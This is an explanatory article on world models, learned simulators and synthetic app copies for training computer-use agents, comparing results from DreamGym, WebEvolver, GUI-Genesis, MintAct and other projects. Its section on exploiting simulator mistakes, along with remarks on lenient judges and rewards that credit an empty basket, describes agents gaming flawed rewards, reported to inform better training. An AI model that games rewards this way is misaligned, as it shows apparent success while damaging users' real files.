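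The benchmark has two parts. In the first, the world model starts from a real screen and predicts the screens that follow in each of 500 recorded phone tasks of 5 to 20 steps. The main score is the share of recorded actions that the predicted screens support before the first failure. In the second, GPT-5.5 acts as an agent inside the simulated phone on 200 tasks in 30 apps, and the score is the share of milestones it reaches in order. Some milestones require a saved item or changed setting to still be there after the agent leaves the app and returns. People checked all 200 tasks in an Android emulator.

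GPT-5.5 also judges the screens. Its context score averages the answers to five yes-or-no questions, including whether the task's objects stay the same, whether typed text and settings persist, and whether the Back button leads somewhere sensible. This table shows six of the benchmark's 12 world models. The first three result columns come from the recorded tasks. "With history" means the model also received up to three earlier screens and actions.

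| World model | Usable-looking screens | Context kept | Recorded actions supported | Milestones reached by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5, with history | 99.4 | 59.5 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.6 | 46.9 | 13.1 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with history | 99.6 | 65.0 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| Code2World | 95.8 | 21.7 | 9.1 | 19.4 |
| Code2World, with history | 96.0 | 38.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
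| gWorld-32B | 91.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| gWorld-32B, with history | 95.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| Flux.2-dev | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly all these models draw screens that look usable, but even the best model's screens support only 16.7% of the recorded actions. Flux.2-dev, a general image generator, makes clean screens that are almost unrelated to the action.

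History improved the context scores considerably but hardly changed the number of recorded actions supported. The researchers examined rollouts with high context scores and found that many still contained a wrong selection, an old search term or a lost saved item. The judge had apparently scored screens too highly when they looked continuous.

GPT-5.5's lead in the last column deserves some caution, because GPT-5.5 served as the world model, the agent and the judge in that test. On the recorded tasks, where it didn't choose the actions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT Image 2 did slightly better than GPT-5.5. The milestones also measure progress inside the simulated phone, and nobody replayed the agent's actions in the real apps.

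The researchers examined 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. They attributed 42% to missing knowledge of how an app or Android behaves, 33% to compounding errors, and 25% to lost context, such as a forgotten search or a home screen whose icons had changed. These causes overlap, but better memory alone would probably leave many of these failures unfixed.

### What carries over to the desktop?

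StateAliasBench and *GUI-CC* both use only phones. But the mathematical argument applies to any software. Guan and colleagues' world model for Microsoft Office also predicts from only the current screenshot and the action, and it is unknown how often aliasing would make its predictions wrong.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* divides a desktop's state into what is visible, hidden application state (such as the selection and unsaved edits), stored files, running processes, and the task's context. It doesn't test world models, so the examples below are inferences from how desktop software works.

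| Hidden state | Action | Possible results | Would the agent's history reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaved edits | Close the document | It closes, or Word asks whether to save | Usually, if the agent made the edits |
| Background process | Open a file that another program is exporting | The file is complete, or part of it is missing | It may show the start of the export but not the end |
| Permissions | Press Ctrl+S | The file is saved, or Windows refuses access | Only if an earlier attempt failed |
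| Remote change | Reopen a shared workbook | It contains the old figures, or a colleague's new ones | No |

Remote changes are the hardest of these. Even a perfect recovery model can't recover a change that left no trace in the agent's history, so giving the world model more of that history won't remove all the uncertainty.

Recovery may be difficult on desktops even when the evidence is available. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, models had to order three screenshots from one recording, often with many unseen actions between them. The best model succeeded in 65.1% of cases. A recovery model's task would be easier in one respect, because it would receive the screenshots in order, along with the agent's actions.

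### Reading the state directly

An agent on a desktop can often look up what the screen doesn't show. If a spreadsheet cell displays 1,240, the screenshot may not show whether somebody typed that number or a formula calculated it, but a short program can find out by reading the workbook file. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works this way. Its main part uses code to read and change files, application databases and the structure of web pages, and passes jobs that need the screen to a helper.

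With Claude Opus 4.8, this agent completed 26.9% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.6% for the same model in an ordinary computer-use set-up. Partial credit rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The agent also managed long tasks better, but direct access seems to have mattered most. When the researchers made the agent's main part work through the screen itself, partial credit fell to 51.3%.

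Agents still need the screen because some programs don't expose their state to code, and some tasks depend on how a chart or an image looks. The helper took part in only 28 of the 108 tasks, yet a version with no access to the screen scored 45.9% in partial credit.

Reading the state also doesn't ensure that an agent uses it correctly. A separate checker inspected the saved results before the agent could finish. It detected, for instance, that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it checked, mostly because it couldn't detect that a value was wrong.

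Yang and colleagues gave this information to an agent, so we can only infer that it would also help a world model. StateAliasBench suggests that the world model would need training to use it, since Code2World and gWorld could make little use of a correct record until hand-written rules had computed the result.

The available data would also have gaps. A file on disk doesn't contain unsaved edits. Accessibility data, the list of interface elements that an operating system provides for screen readers, can include a button's status or the text in a field. But its quality varies between programs, and it describes the interface rather than the files behind it.

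For some dangerous actions, though, looking up one fact is easier than predicting a screen. In the budget example, a short script could read the open workbook's full path before the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

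## Can an agent be trained inside a learned simulator?

A world model can also stand in for the software during training. The agent practises on predicted screens, where it can't delete anything real, and may not need the predictions once training is over. However, a wrong prediction during training can teach the agent a mistake that it repeats, whereas one during lookahead planning can spoil a single decision, and the next real screenshot may reveal the error.

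### The training loop

1. The agent attempts tasks on the real software, and the system records every observation and action. Existing recordings can also serve.
2. The world model learns from these recordings to predict the next observation.
3. The policy attempts tasks inside the world model, which answers each action with a predicted observation.
4. A judge, or the world model itself, scores each imagined attempt.
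5. Training strengthens the actions that led to imagined success, either through reinforcement learning or by imitating only the successful attempts.
6. The updated policy returns to the real software, and its new attempts supply data for the next round.

This is essentially Dyna, a method Richard Sutton published in 1991 that trains a policy on both real and simulated experience. Step 6 matters because a better policy reaches situations that the old recordings don't contain. Chu and colleagues point out that an agent's own attempts supply data from the situations where it has to make decisions, which is where the world model most needs to be accurate.

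### DreamGym

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues present DreamGym, which simulates everything in text. On a shopping site, for example, a state is a list of the items and buttons on the page, without the underlying code. They argue that an agent can learn from varied situations with believable consequences, even if those situations don't exactly copy real pages.

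The world model is Llama-3.1-8B. To predict the result of an action, it reads the task, the attempt so far and several similar steps from a store of past experience. The system finds the similar steps by turning each state and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picking the closest matches. The model reasons in writing about what the action would do, then outputs the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 at every other step.

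The store of examples starts with real recordings and grows as the agent practises. This keeps the examples close to the agent's current behaviour, but an error in one imagined step could spread to later predictions.

DreamGym also invents tasks. It first scores each existing task by how much the rewards vary over n attempts:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²,

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and r̄ is the average. If four of eight attempts succeed, V is 0.25, its maximum. If one succeeds, V is 0.11, and if all succeed or all fail, it is zero. The world model then writes variations on the high-scoring tasks. This suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. A high score doesn't always mean that a task is suitably difficult, though. If the simulator judged a task more or less at random, that task would also score close to 0.25.

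Chen and colleagues trained three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two common algorithms, GRPO and PPO. PPO trains a second model to estimate future rewards. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks.

| Benchmark and algorithm | 80,000 real steps | Imagined practice only | Imagined practice, then 5,000 real steps |
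|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GRPO | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| WebShop, PPO | 64.1% | 61.2% | 67.9% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 67.0% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| WebArena-Lite, GRPO | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| WebArena-Lite, PPO | 6.3% | 11.8% | 12.7% |

On WebShop, training in the simulator worked nearly as well as training in the real environment, but on ALFWorld it did worse with every model and both algorithms. Agents that trained in the simulator and then trained a little in the real environment beat agents trained on 80,000 real steps in 15 of 18 comparisons.

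The gain on WebArena-Lite is smaller than it looks, at about nine more completed tasks. Chen and colleagues describe success rates above 30%, but the results they report range from 9.1% to 14.5%, so the 30% may refer to a relative gain. Practice in the real environment was also at a disadvantage because the team could run only four sessions at once, some attempts failed to execute properly, and WebArena's checker misjudged some tasks. Better equipment might have changed the comparison considerably.

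The more elaborate parts of DreamGym seem to help. In one test on WebShop, the success rate fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without the store of experience, 57.3% without task generation and 55.8% without written reasoning.

### How much real practice did it save?

Going from 80,000 real steps to 5,000 is a 94% reduction, but this includes only the policy's own practice. The world model had already been trained on 3,600 recorded trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps per trajectory, which Chen and colleagues give as typical, that adds between 36,000 and 52,000 steps per benchmark. With those included, the reduction is roughly half on WebShop (from 80,000 to about 41,000) and 29% on ALFWorld (from 80,000 to about 57,000).

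The actual saving is somewhere in between. Many of the recordings already existed, including human demonstrations for WebShop and attempts by leading agents on WebArena's public leaderboard. The same simulator can also train several policies. The simulator may need less data too, since WebShop success already exceeded 50% with one trained on 10,000 steps. On WebArena, training in the simulator also took only a fifth to a third of the time and computation needed for training in the real environment.

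A developer working with Word, Excel or PowerPoint could start from the recordings in GUI-360°, but someone would probably have to make recordings first for a specialised accounting program.

### Improving the policy and the simulator together

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy and a world model, both starting from Llama-3.3-70B, in successive rounds. The agent attempted 1,516 tasks on live websites, and the original Llama model judged which attempts had succeeded. The policy learned from the successful attempts, and the world model learned from the collected trajectories to predict the next page as a list of its elements.

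After two rounds, the agent practised inside the world model on tasks it had failed on the real sites, taking up to seven steps per attempt. The team kept the attempts the judge considered successful and trained a final policy on real and imagined successes together.

| Training | WebVoyager, 473 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| One round on real sites | 38.7% | 15.1% |
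| Three rounds on real sites | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Synthetic attempts without a world model | 39.0% | 18.9% |
| WebEvolver | 42.5% | 22.6% |

More real practice had stopped helping, but practice inside the world model raised success on WebVoyager by 3.8 percentage points. Compared with training on synthetic attempts made without a world model, which is the fairest comparison, the gain was 3.5 points, or about 17 tasks. The same comparison on Mind2Web-Live shows a gain of only two tasks. Also using the world model to look two steps ahead raised WebVoyager success to 51.4%, but GPT-4o scored the options, so this further gain also depended on GPT-4o's judgment.

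When an agent succeeds in the simulator at a task it failed in the real environment, it may have found a better approach, or the simulator may have made the task easier. Fang and colleagues consider invented page content a minor problem and suggest that the extra variety may even help. This seems reasonable when the agent is learning to navigate an unfamiliar page, but is less reassuring when it has to learn what a Save or Delete button does.

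*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems in which world models and agents improve together. One of them, COMAP, predicts future feedback and uses it to refine the agent's actions.

### What happened on the desktop?

*Dyna-Think* (2025), by Yu, Peng and colleagues, tests an agent on desktop software, where DreamGym and WebEvolver were not tested. The agent reads text lists of interface elements instead of screenshots. It predicts the results of its actions within its own written reasoning rather than in a separate simulator.

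To teach it this, the team started with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. GPT-4o removed everything unrelated to the chosen action or its expected result, and Qwen2.5-32B learned to imitate what was left. The agent then made 116 attempts at tasks on real virtual machines, and learned from them either to predict the next state or to criticise its own predictions. For instance, if it planned to copy a file into a folder, it might question whether that folder existed. Finally, the agent learned to imitate its 35 successful attempts.

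The team compared this with the WebEvolver method, in which the agent practices in a separate simulator. The OSWorld column covers 174 tasks, some modified from the originals. Both columns show averages over several runs.

| Training after the first imitation stage | OSWorld tasks | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 26.9% |
| Imitating real successes | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| Imitating real and simulated successes | 24.1% | 20.9% |
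| Learning to predict the next state, then imitating real successes | 25.9% | 34.9% |
| Learning to criticise predictions, then imitating real successes | 26.6% | 32.8% |

Simulated practice made no clear difference on OSWorld, where the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On Windows, it lowered the success rate by 7.5 points compared with imitating real successes alone. The simulator had learned from only 116 trajectories, all from OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop, whereas DreamGym's simulators had thousands. A well-trained desktop simulator might therefore do much better.

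Learning to predict helped more than practising on predictions. It raised success on both benchmarks without any more real attempts. Yu and colleagues later added 703 attempts at invented tasks to the prediction stage. They didn't need to check whether these attempts had succeeded, because a failed attempt still shows what each action did. The agent then solved more tasks at least once in three tries, but it didn't solve them reliably.

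### Imagined futures with real rewards

Imagine-then-Plan, the system by Liu and colleagues that chooses how many steps to imagine, combines imagination with practice in the actual environment. Its world model learns from expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, then stays fixed. In the last training stage, the agent imagines a few steps before acting in the actual environment. Its reward comes only from that environment, minus a small penalty for each imagined step and each action.

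With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the system succeeded on 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.7% for plain imitation and 82.1% for the best other training method in the main comparison. On WebShop it reached 68.1%, compared with 52.3% and 61.2% respectively. But without the final stage, its ALFWorld success rate was only 71.4%, hardly better than plain imitation. The result therefore depended on practice with real rewards, while the other methods in the main comparison mostly learned by imitation. None of the tests involved desktop software.

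### When is a language model accurate enough?

Li, Wang and colleagues tested language models as simulators of five text environments in *From Word to World* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded attempts by GPT-4o for each environment in the table. Seven agents then attempted tasks inside each simulator, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The last three columns of the table are averages over the seven agents.

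| Environment | Exact next state, best untrained model | Exact next state, trained model | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
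| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The TextWorld predictions are more accurate than they appear, because different wording can describe the same state. WebShop was harder to simulate, mainly because a model can't predict which products a search will return. When the simulation started from real search results, GPT-4o's success rate on replay rose from 56% of its real success rate to nearly 100%.

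The amount of data needed also depended on the environment. In the three environments with fixed rules, accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 trajectories. WebShop needed about 70,000, and in a fifth environment, where agents call programming interfaces, accuracy was still improving at 160,000 examples. Excel probably resembles both kinds, because its menus follow fixed rules but a workbook can contain almost anything.

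The researchers also used the WebShop simulator to check purchases, which the agent can't undo. Before buying, the agent simulated the checkout and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents completed more tasks. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3%, and GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7% to 33.3%. Allowing more than two checks didn't consistently help. The test measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many wrong purchases the checks prevented.

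### Learning to exploit the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a simulator of Excel always predicts that Ctrl+S saves the workbook as a new file. An agent practising with the budget workbook can press F12, type a new name and save, or just press Ctrl+S. Both earn the full reward in the simulator, but Ctrl+S takes fewer steps. If training favours short attempts, the agent will learn to press Ctrl+S, and on the real computer it will overwrite last year's budget.

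An agent can learn to exploit a simulator's errors without detecting them, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward. Suppose ten strategies each succeed half the time on real software, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking strategy will appear to succeed about 65% of the time. With 100 strategies, that figure rises to about 75%. Searching through more strategies can therefore raise the agent's score in the simulator without improving its performance on real software.

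In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, an agent practised dodging fireballs in a learned simulation of the game Doom and found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, no better than moving at random.

Evidence from software agents is less direct. In Li and colleagues' TextWorld test, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator, but only 69% of its attempts succeeded when replayed in the real environment. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 76%. Neither agent had trained in the simulator, so the false successes were accidental. Training on the simulator's rewards could make them more common.

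Chen and colleagues derive a condition under which imagined practice is certain to help. In simplified form, it is

real gain ≥ imagined gain − U − 2Δ,

Δ = ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)².

U is a penalty that grows with how far one update changes the policy. Δ is a discounted-reward version of the simulation lemma's bound, and it counts twice because the simulator may overestimate the new policy and underestimate the old one. ε_R is again the largest reward error, ε_P is the largest share of probability the simulator puts on wrong next states, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor.

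With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and perfect reward predictions, an ε_P of 3% makes 2Δ equal to 10.8. The total reward can't exceed 10, so the condition guarantees nothing. Training may still work, as DreamGym's results show, but its success depends on which mistakes the policy encounters. Chen and colleagues argue that a simulator can keep both errors very small with little training data, but this is hard to ensure because both are worst-case errors.

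### How well do the remedies work?

Fresh real data can correct a simulator's mistake after the policy starts to exploit it, because the new recordings show what the action really does. In WebEvolver, a second round of data raised GPT-4o's overall rating of first-step predictions from 50.5% to 72.9%. Ratings of predictions three steps ahead didn't improve (46.3% before and 45.3% after). In the phone experiment, longer training on a single batch of imagined attempts reduced success, which suggests that old practice data can also become a problem.

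Short rollouts give errors less time to build up. They can start from recorded states in the middle of a task, so the agent still practises the later steps. WebEvolver's ratings support this approach, since they fall from 72.9% at the first step to 45.3% at the third. However, a rollout of two or three steps seldom reaches the end of a task, so training needs an estimate of whether the attempt would have succeeded, and that estimate can also be wrong. None of the four agent systems seems to have been used to compare short and long rollouts directly in training.

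Another remedy is to make uncertain predictions less rewarding. Developers can train several world models and subtract a penalty where they disagree:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers have used this approach with simulated robots, but there seems to be no test of it with computer-use agents. It would also miss shared mistakes. If every model learned from recordings in which Ctrl+S was harmless, they would all agree that it was safe. Ha and Schmidhuber tried a simpler version, making the simulation more random so that the agent couldn't rely on its flaws. One agent trained this way survived for about 900 steps in the simulation and 1,100 in the real game.

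The most direct remedy is to check imagined successes on the real software before training on them. WebEvolver's judge was given only imagined pages, so it could easily miss a believable mistake. Li and colleagues' results show that replaying the actions in a virtual machine would expose many such mistakes, though this requires one real attempt per imagined success. Repeating the exact clicks can also reject a good strategy because a button has moved, so it is safer to let the agent attempt the task again. DreamGym, with 5,000 real steps, and Imagine-then-Plan, in its final stage, go further by training on real outcomes. Both improved success, but neither experiment separates the effect of correcting exploited errors from the ordinary benefits of more practice.

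Hu and colleagues warn that even rewards based on observable evidence, such as a changed web address, can be incomplete or exploitable. An adequate check on the budget task would therefore have to examine both files, because checking only for the new figures would pass an agent that had destroyed the old ones.

### The simulator has to learn from mistakes too

General knowledge of software isn't enough to make a reliable simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that training on recorded interactions can improve a language model's predictions of what actions do. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 without such training was a less useful world model for ALFWorld than much smaller models that had it.

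The recordings also need to include poor decisions, because an agent in training will make many of them. Li and colleagues kept failed attempts in their data, and Chen and colleagues added attempts by an agent that acted at random. It is less clear how much this helps. In a ScienceWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with 1,000 from each of four agents. The success rate on replay for GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent outside that group, rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, close to its real success rate of 12.6%. But the average for all four agents outside the group hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%.

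More varied recordings may still miss rare mistakes. For example, a simulator is unlikely to learn that pressing Ctrl+S can destroy last year's budget unless some recordings show a file being overwritten and the old figures missing afterwards. Developers can make such recordings safely in a virtual machine. But developers who can run enough virtual machines may prefer to train the agent in them directly, or in a copy of the program written as ordinary code.

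## Can purpose-built copies of software serve for practice?

A synthetic environment is working software that a person or a model writes so that agents can practise without using the real application. If an agent deletes an email in a copy of a mail program, the copy's code removes a row from a small database, and the email is still gone two hundred steps later. A learned simulator has to keep predicting that the email is gone, and many fail to. A developer can reset the copy just by reloading the original database. A program can also check the copy's database to see whether the agent deleted the right email, so the reward doesn't depend on what a screenshot shows.

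A purpose-built copy can still be inaccurate. If its developer forgot that the real program moves deleted mail to a Trash folder, the copy will erase the mail permanently, and the agent will wrongly learn that deletion can't be undone. But the mistake is in a few lines of code, so a developer can fix it, and it is much easier to find than a mistake in a learned simulator.

### From a recording to a working app

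GUI-Genesis, which Cao and colleagues released in February 2026, makes copies of WeChat mini-apps. Each copy is a small website that runs on the developers' machines, and the system writes a separate one for every task. A copy for ordering a burger therefore needs a menu, a basket and a checkout, but none of the real app's other features.

1. An agent attempts the task in the real app, and the system saves the screenshots and actions. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, because even a failed one shows what the pages look like and how they connect.
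2. A coding model reads this recording and writes detailed instructions for the copy. They call for a phone-sized window, a similar visual style, and a local database in place of the real server. They also call for wrong options beside the right one, so that an agent can't succeed by choosing the only item on the list.
3. The model lists the files it needs and writes them one at a time, including a function that calculates the reward from the database.
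4. The model reviews its own code, then writes a test script that carries out the ideal sequence of actions in a browser. The script checks that the buttons work and that the reward arrives.
5. If a check fails, the model tries again, up to five attempts in all.

For the task "order a beef burger without onions", the paper gives this reward as an example:

r = α × [the basket contains a burger] + (1 − α) × [the basket contains no onion]

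Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions earns 0.5, and so does an empty basket, because it contains no onions. The formula is only an illustration, and a real checker might include more conditions, but the example shows how easily a sensible-looking reward can give an agent credit for doing nothing.

The system produced 1,118 copies for $302, or about 27 cents each. Only 27% passed their checks on the first attempt, and 83% passed within five. The remaining 194 or so never passed. According to the paper's results section, the team kept the last version of each failed copy so that agents trained on copies and agents trained on live apps would have the same tasks. This conflicts with the paper's description of the method, in which only passing copies enter the training pool. Some of the training therefore probably took place in apps with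 faults such as a broken button or a wrong reward.

### Cheap practice, similar results

Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 969 tasks, once in the live apps and twice in the copies, with different rewards. They then tested each version of the agent on 149 other tasks, both in the live apps, where people judged the results, and in copies of those apps, where the reward code judged them.

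| Where the agent practised | Source of the reward | Live tasks completed | Tasks completed in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | None | 55 (36.9%) | 58 (38.9%) |
| Live apps | Vision-language model | 61 (40.9%) | 66 (44.3%) |
| Copies | Vision-language model | 62 (41.6%) | 71 (47.7%) |
| Copies | Code | 63 (42.3%) | 73 (49.0%) |

Practice in the copies seems to have been about as useful as practice in the live apps, and far cheaper. The paper presents it as better, but the difference is two tasks, which could easily be chance. Cao and colleagues estimate that 12,000 attempts in live apps would cost over $28,000 in rented phones and judging. The copies avoid both costs, although developers still have to pay for the computers that run and train the agent.

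The results are also weak evidence that exact rewards produce better agents. When code replaced the vision-language model's verdicts, the agent completed one more live task. Code saves money, and it may matter more in longer training, where an agent has more time to discover what a lenient judge will accept.

After practicing in the copies with code rewards, the agent completed 15 more tasks in the copies and 8 more in the live apps, so roughly half of the improvement carried over. This is one measure of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when an agent moves from simulated to real software. In another experiment, agents kept improving as the number of training copies rose from 240 to 969, but they were tested only in copies, so it is unclear whether a larger collection would keep improving performance in live apps.

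### One app, many tasks

An app written for a single task may work properly only along the expected route. To avoid this, *ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent build the app first. The agent drafts a product description, writes the pages and data, reviews the result, and repeats. A second stage then adds tasks and writes a checker for each. It adds several related tasks together, which makes the app less likely to suit only one of them.

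An agent then attempts every task. If it fails, human experts decide whether the agent or the app was at fault, and send faulty apps back for repair. The system has produced over 100 environments and 1,000 tasks for phones, desktops and car screens. Its published benchmark has 120 phone tasks in 63 apps, all checked by hand, while the desktop apps are available only as demonstrations.

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 94 web apps built in a similar way. One agent plans each app from web research and screenshots, another writes it, and a third opens it in a browser, tries every control and reports anything that differs from the plan. The same mail app can start with an empty inbox, an approaching project deadline or a large backlog, depending on the data the system loads. Each practice session has its own data, so many agents can use one app at once without seeing each other's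 changes.

In *MintAct*, an Apple project (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents invented entire phone and desktop systems instead of copying particular apps. They first wrote four base systems with help from people. A model then listed the skills involved in recordings of real phone and computer use, such as filling in a form or setting a reminder. For each group of skills, a coding agent adapted one of the base systems and added tasks, which it revised until they were solvable.

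This produced 3,348 environments with about 16,300 tasks. The environments run in a browser without a virtual machine, so they need considerably less hardware than the team's Ubuntu desktops, which each had 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory.

### Making real programs ready for practice

A developer can also keep the real program and automate its setup. In *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent installs a desktop program in a virtual machine, fixes any problems that keep it from starting, and saves the steps so that other machines can repeat them. The system covers 16 programs, including LibreOffice, GIMP, Blender and Audacity. It also gives agents about 404 text commands for jobs that would be slow with a mouse, such as changing many cells or exporting a file.

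The system creates tasks from real documents, and a language model, Kimi K2.5, attempts them. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged 4,923 of the attempts good enough to keep, and the team trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to imitate these. Shi and colleagues also briefly describe *Gym-Anything* by Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), which turns arbitrary applications into practice environments and trains a model on successful attempts. Its agents work only through the graphical interface.

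Wrapping a real program removes much of the doubt about accuracy. Save As in LibreOffice, for example, runs LibreOffice's own code. But the developer has to run virtual machines again, and the environment is somewhat slower than a small website.

The next table brings together the five projects with detailed results. CUA-Gym combines its 94 web copies with 16 real desktop programs.

| Project | Practice software | Tasks | Training | Result outside its own environments |
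|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Genesis | 1,118 copies of phone mini-apps, 969 of them for training | One per copy | Reinforcement learning | From 55 to 63 of 149 live phone tasks |
| ScaleWoB | Over 100 copies | Over 1,000 | None | Five agents ranked in the same order on 20 real phone tasks |
| CUA-Gym | 94 web copies and 16 real desktop programs | 32,112 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | OSWorld-Verified: from 54.5% to 62.1%, and from 62.2% to 72.6% for a larger model |
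| CUA-Universe | 16 real desktop programs | 4,923 successful attempts used | Imitation | 244 OSWorld tasks: from 21.7% to 23.4% with the screen only, and from 24.6% to 40.2% with text commands |
| MintAct | 3,348 invented phone and desktop environments | About 16,300 | Reinforcement learning | OSWorld-Verified: from 33.9% to 38.6% |

### What the desktop results measure

CUA-Gym's gains of 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points are the largest in the table for agents that use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. But its training mixed web copies with real desktop programs, and the smaller model improved most in LibreOffice Calc, VS Code and tasks that use several programs. The training also included imitating 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The OSWorld score therefore can't show how much the copies contributed.

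On WebArena, which is a closer match for the web copies, the two models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues also report that increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 brought gains that more practice in the same environments didn't. This suggests that variety matters, although the environments again included both copies and real programs.

CUA-Universe reports a gain of 16.8 points on OSWorld, but this compares the trained model with text commands to the same model without them. With the screen alone, training raised success by only 1.7 points, or about four tasks. The untrained model also had the commands but made little use of them, so much of what the agent learned was when to type a command instead of clicking. That skill is useful, but the results don't show that the agent got much better at using the mouse.

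Shi and colleagues also trained a version only on the eight programs that OSWorld doesn't use. With text commands allowed, this training raised the success rate on OSWorld by 3.2 points, compared with 16.0 points for training on all 16 programs. Most of the benefit therefore depended on practising in the programs used in the test.

### Better in the copies, worse on the real desktop

MintAct provides the clearest test of transfer to the desktop, because one of its experiments used only invented environments for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues ran this training on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, the original and one that had already learned from recorded attempts, many of them on real phone and desktop software. The figures are success rates in percent.

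| Training | Invented desktops | OSWorld-Verified | Invented phones | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.3 | 33.9 | 26.9 | 47.6 |
| Original model, then practice in invented environments | 67.9 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 60.3 |
| Model trained on recordings | 50.0 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 63.8 |
| Model trained on recordings, then practice in invented environments | 66.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 59.8 |
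| Model trained on recordings, then practice in real software | 56.4 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 |

Practice in the invented environments helped the original model on both real benchmarks. On phones, the model gained 18.7 points in the invented environments and 12.7 on AndroidWorld. On desktops, it gained 28.6 points in the invented environments but only 4.7 on the real benchmark. Phone screens may be easier to imitate because they contain less, but the phone and desktop tests also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is rough.

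The model that had already learned from recordings improved in the invented environments but got worse on both real benchmarks. On OSWorld it lost 3.2 points, or about 12 tasks, whereas practice in real software raised its score by 5.7 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that invented environments help most when an agent has had little exposure to the real software.

Their evidence for this includes iPhone tasks, for which the agent had no real training data. On these tasks, practice in the invented environments raised the success rate of the model trained on recordings from 12.8% to 22.3%, but practice on real Android and Ubuntu software raised it more, to 24.8%.

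The comparison somewhat favours real software, because practice on it took place in the same Ubuntu and Android environments that the benchmarks use. An office with its own accounting program might have no such environment for an agent to practise in. But the results are a good reason to test any agent on real software before and after it practises in copies, since the scores in the copies alone would not have shown the decline.

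In the invented environments, the same language model provided the rewards during training and scored the held-out tasks, so some of the agent's improvement there may have come from learning what that model accepts.

### What a copy leaves out

A copy contains only what its author thought to include. A coding agent asked to imitate Excel might build a grid, some formulas and a Save As window, but leave out links between workbooks and the message that appears when a colleague has the file open. A computer-use agent that practised on this copy would encounter both for the first time on a user's computer.

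Cao and colleagues found that tasks sometimes took more steps in live apps than in the copies because of pop-ups and loading screens. The copies responded in 0.42 seconds on average, so an agent had little reason to learn to wait. In a slow desktop program, the same agent might click Save twice because nothing seemed to happen the first time. Developers could prepare agents for these conditions by adding delays, pop-ups and untidy layouts to the copies at random, much as robotics researchers often vary their simulators. The GUI-Genesis experiment doesn't show how much this would help a computer-use agent.

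The choice of tasks can also make practice too easy. CUA-Gym has a strong agent attempt each task to check that it is solvable, and GUI-Genesis relies on a test script written by the model that built the app. These checks remove impossible tasks, but they may also remove solvable ones that the agent or script couldn't complete. ScaleWoB's human experts can keep tasks that are hard but fair, but this takes up their time. However, a coding model can write an app without being good at using it, and in several cases Cao and colleagues' model couldn't successfully navigate a working app it had built.

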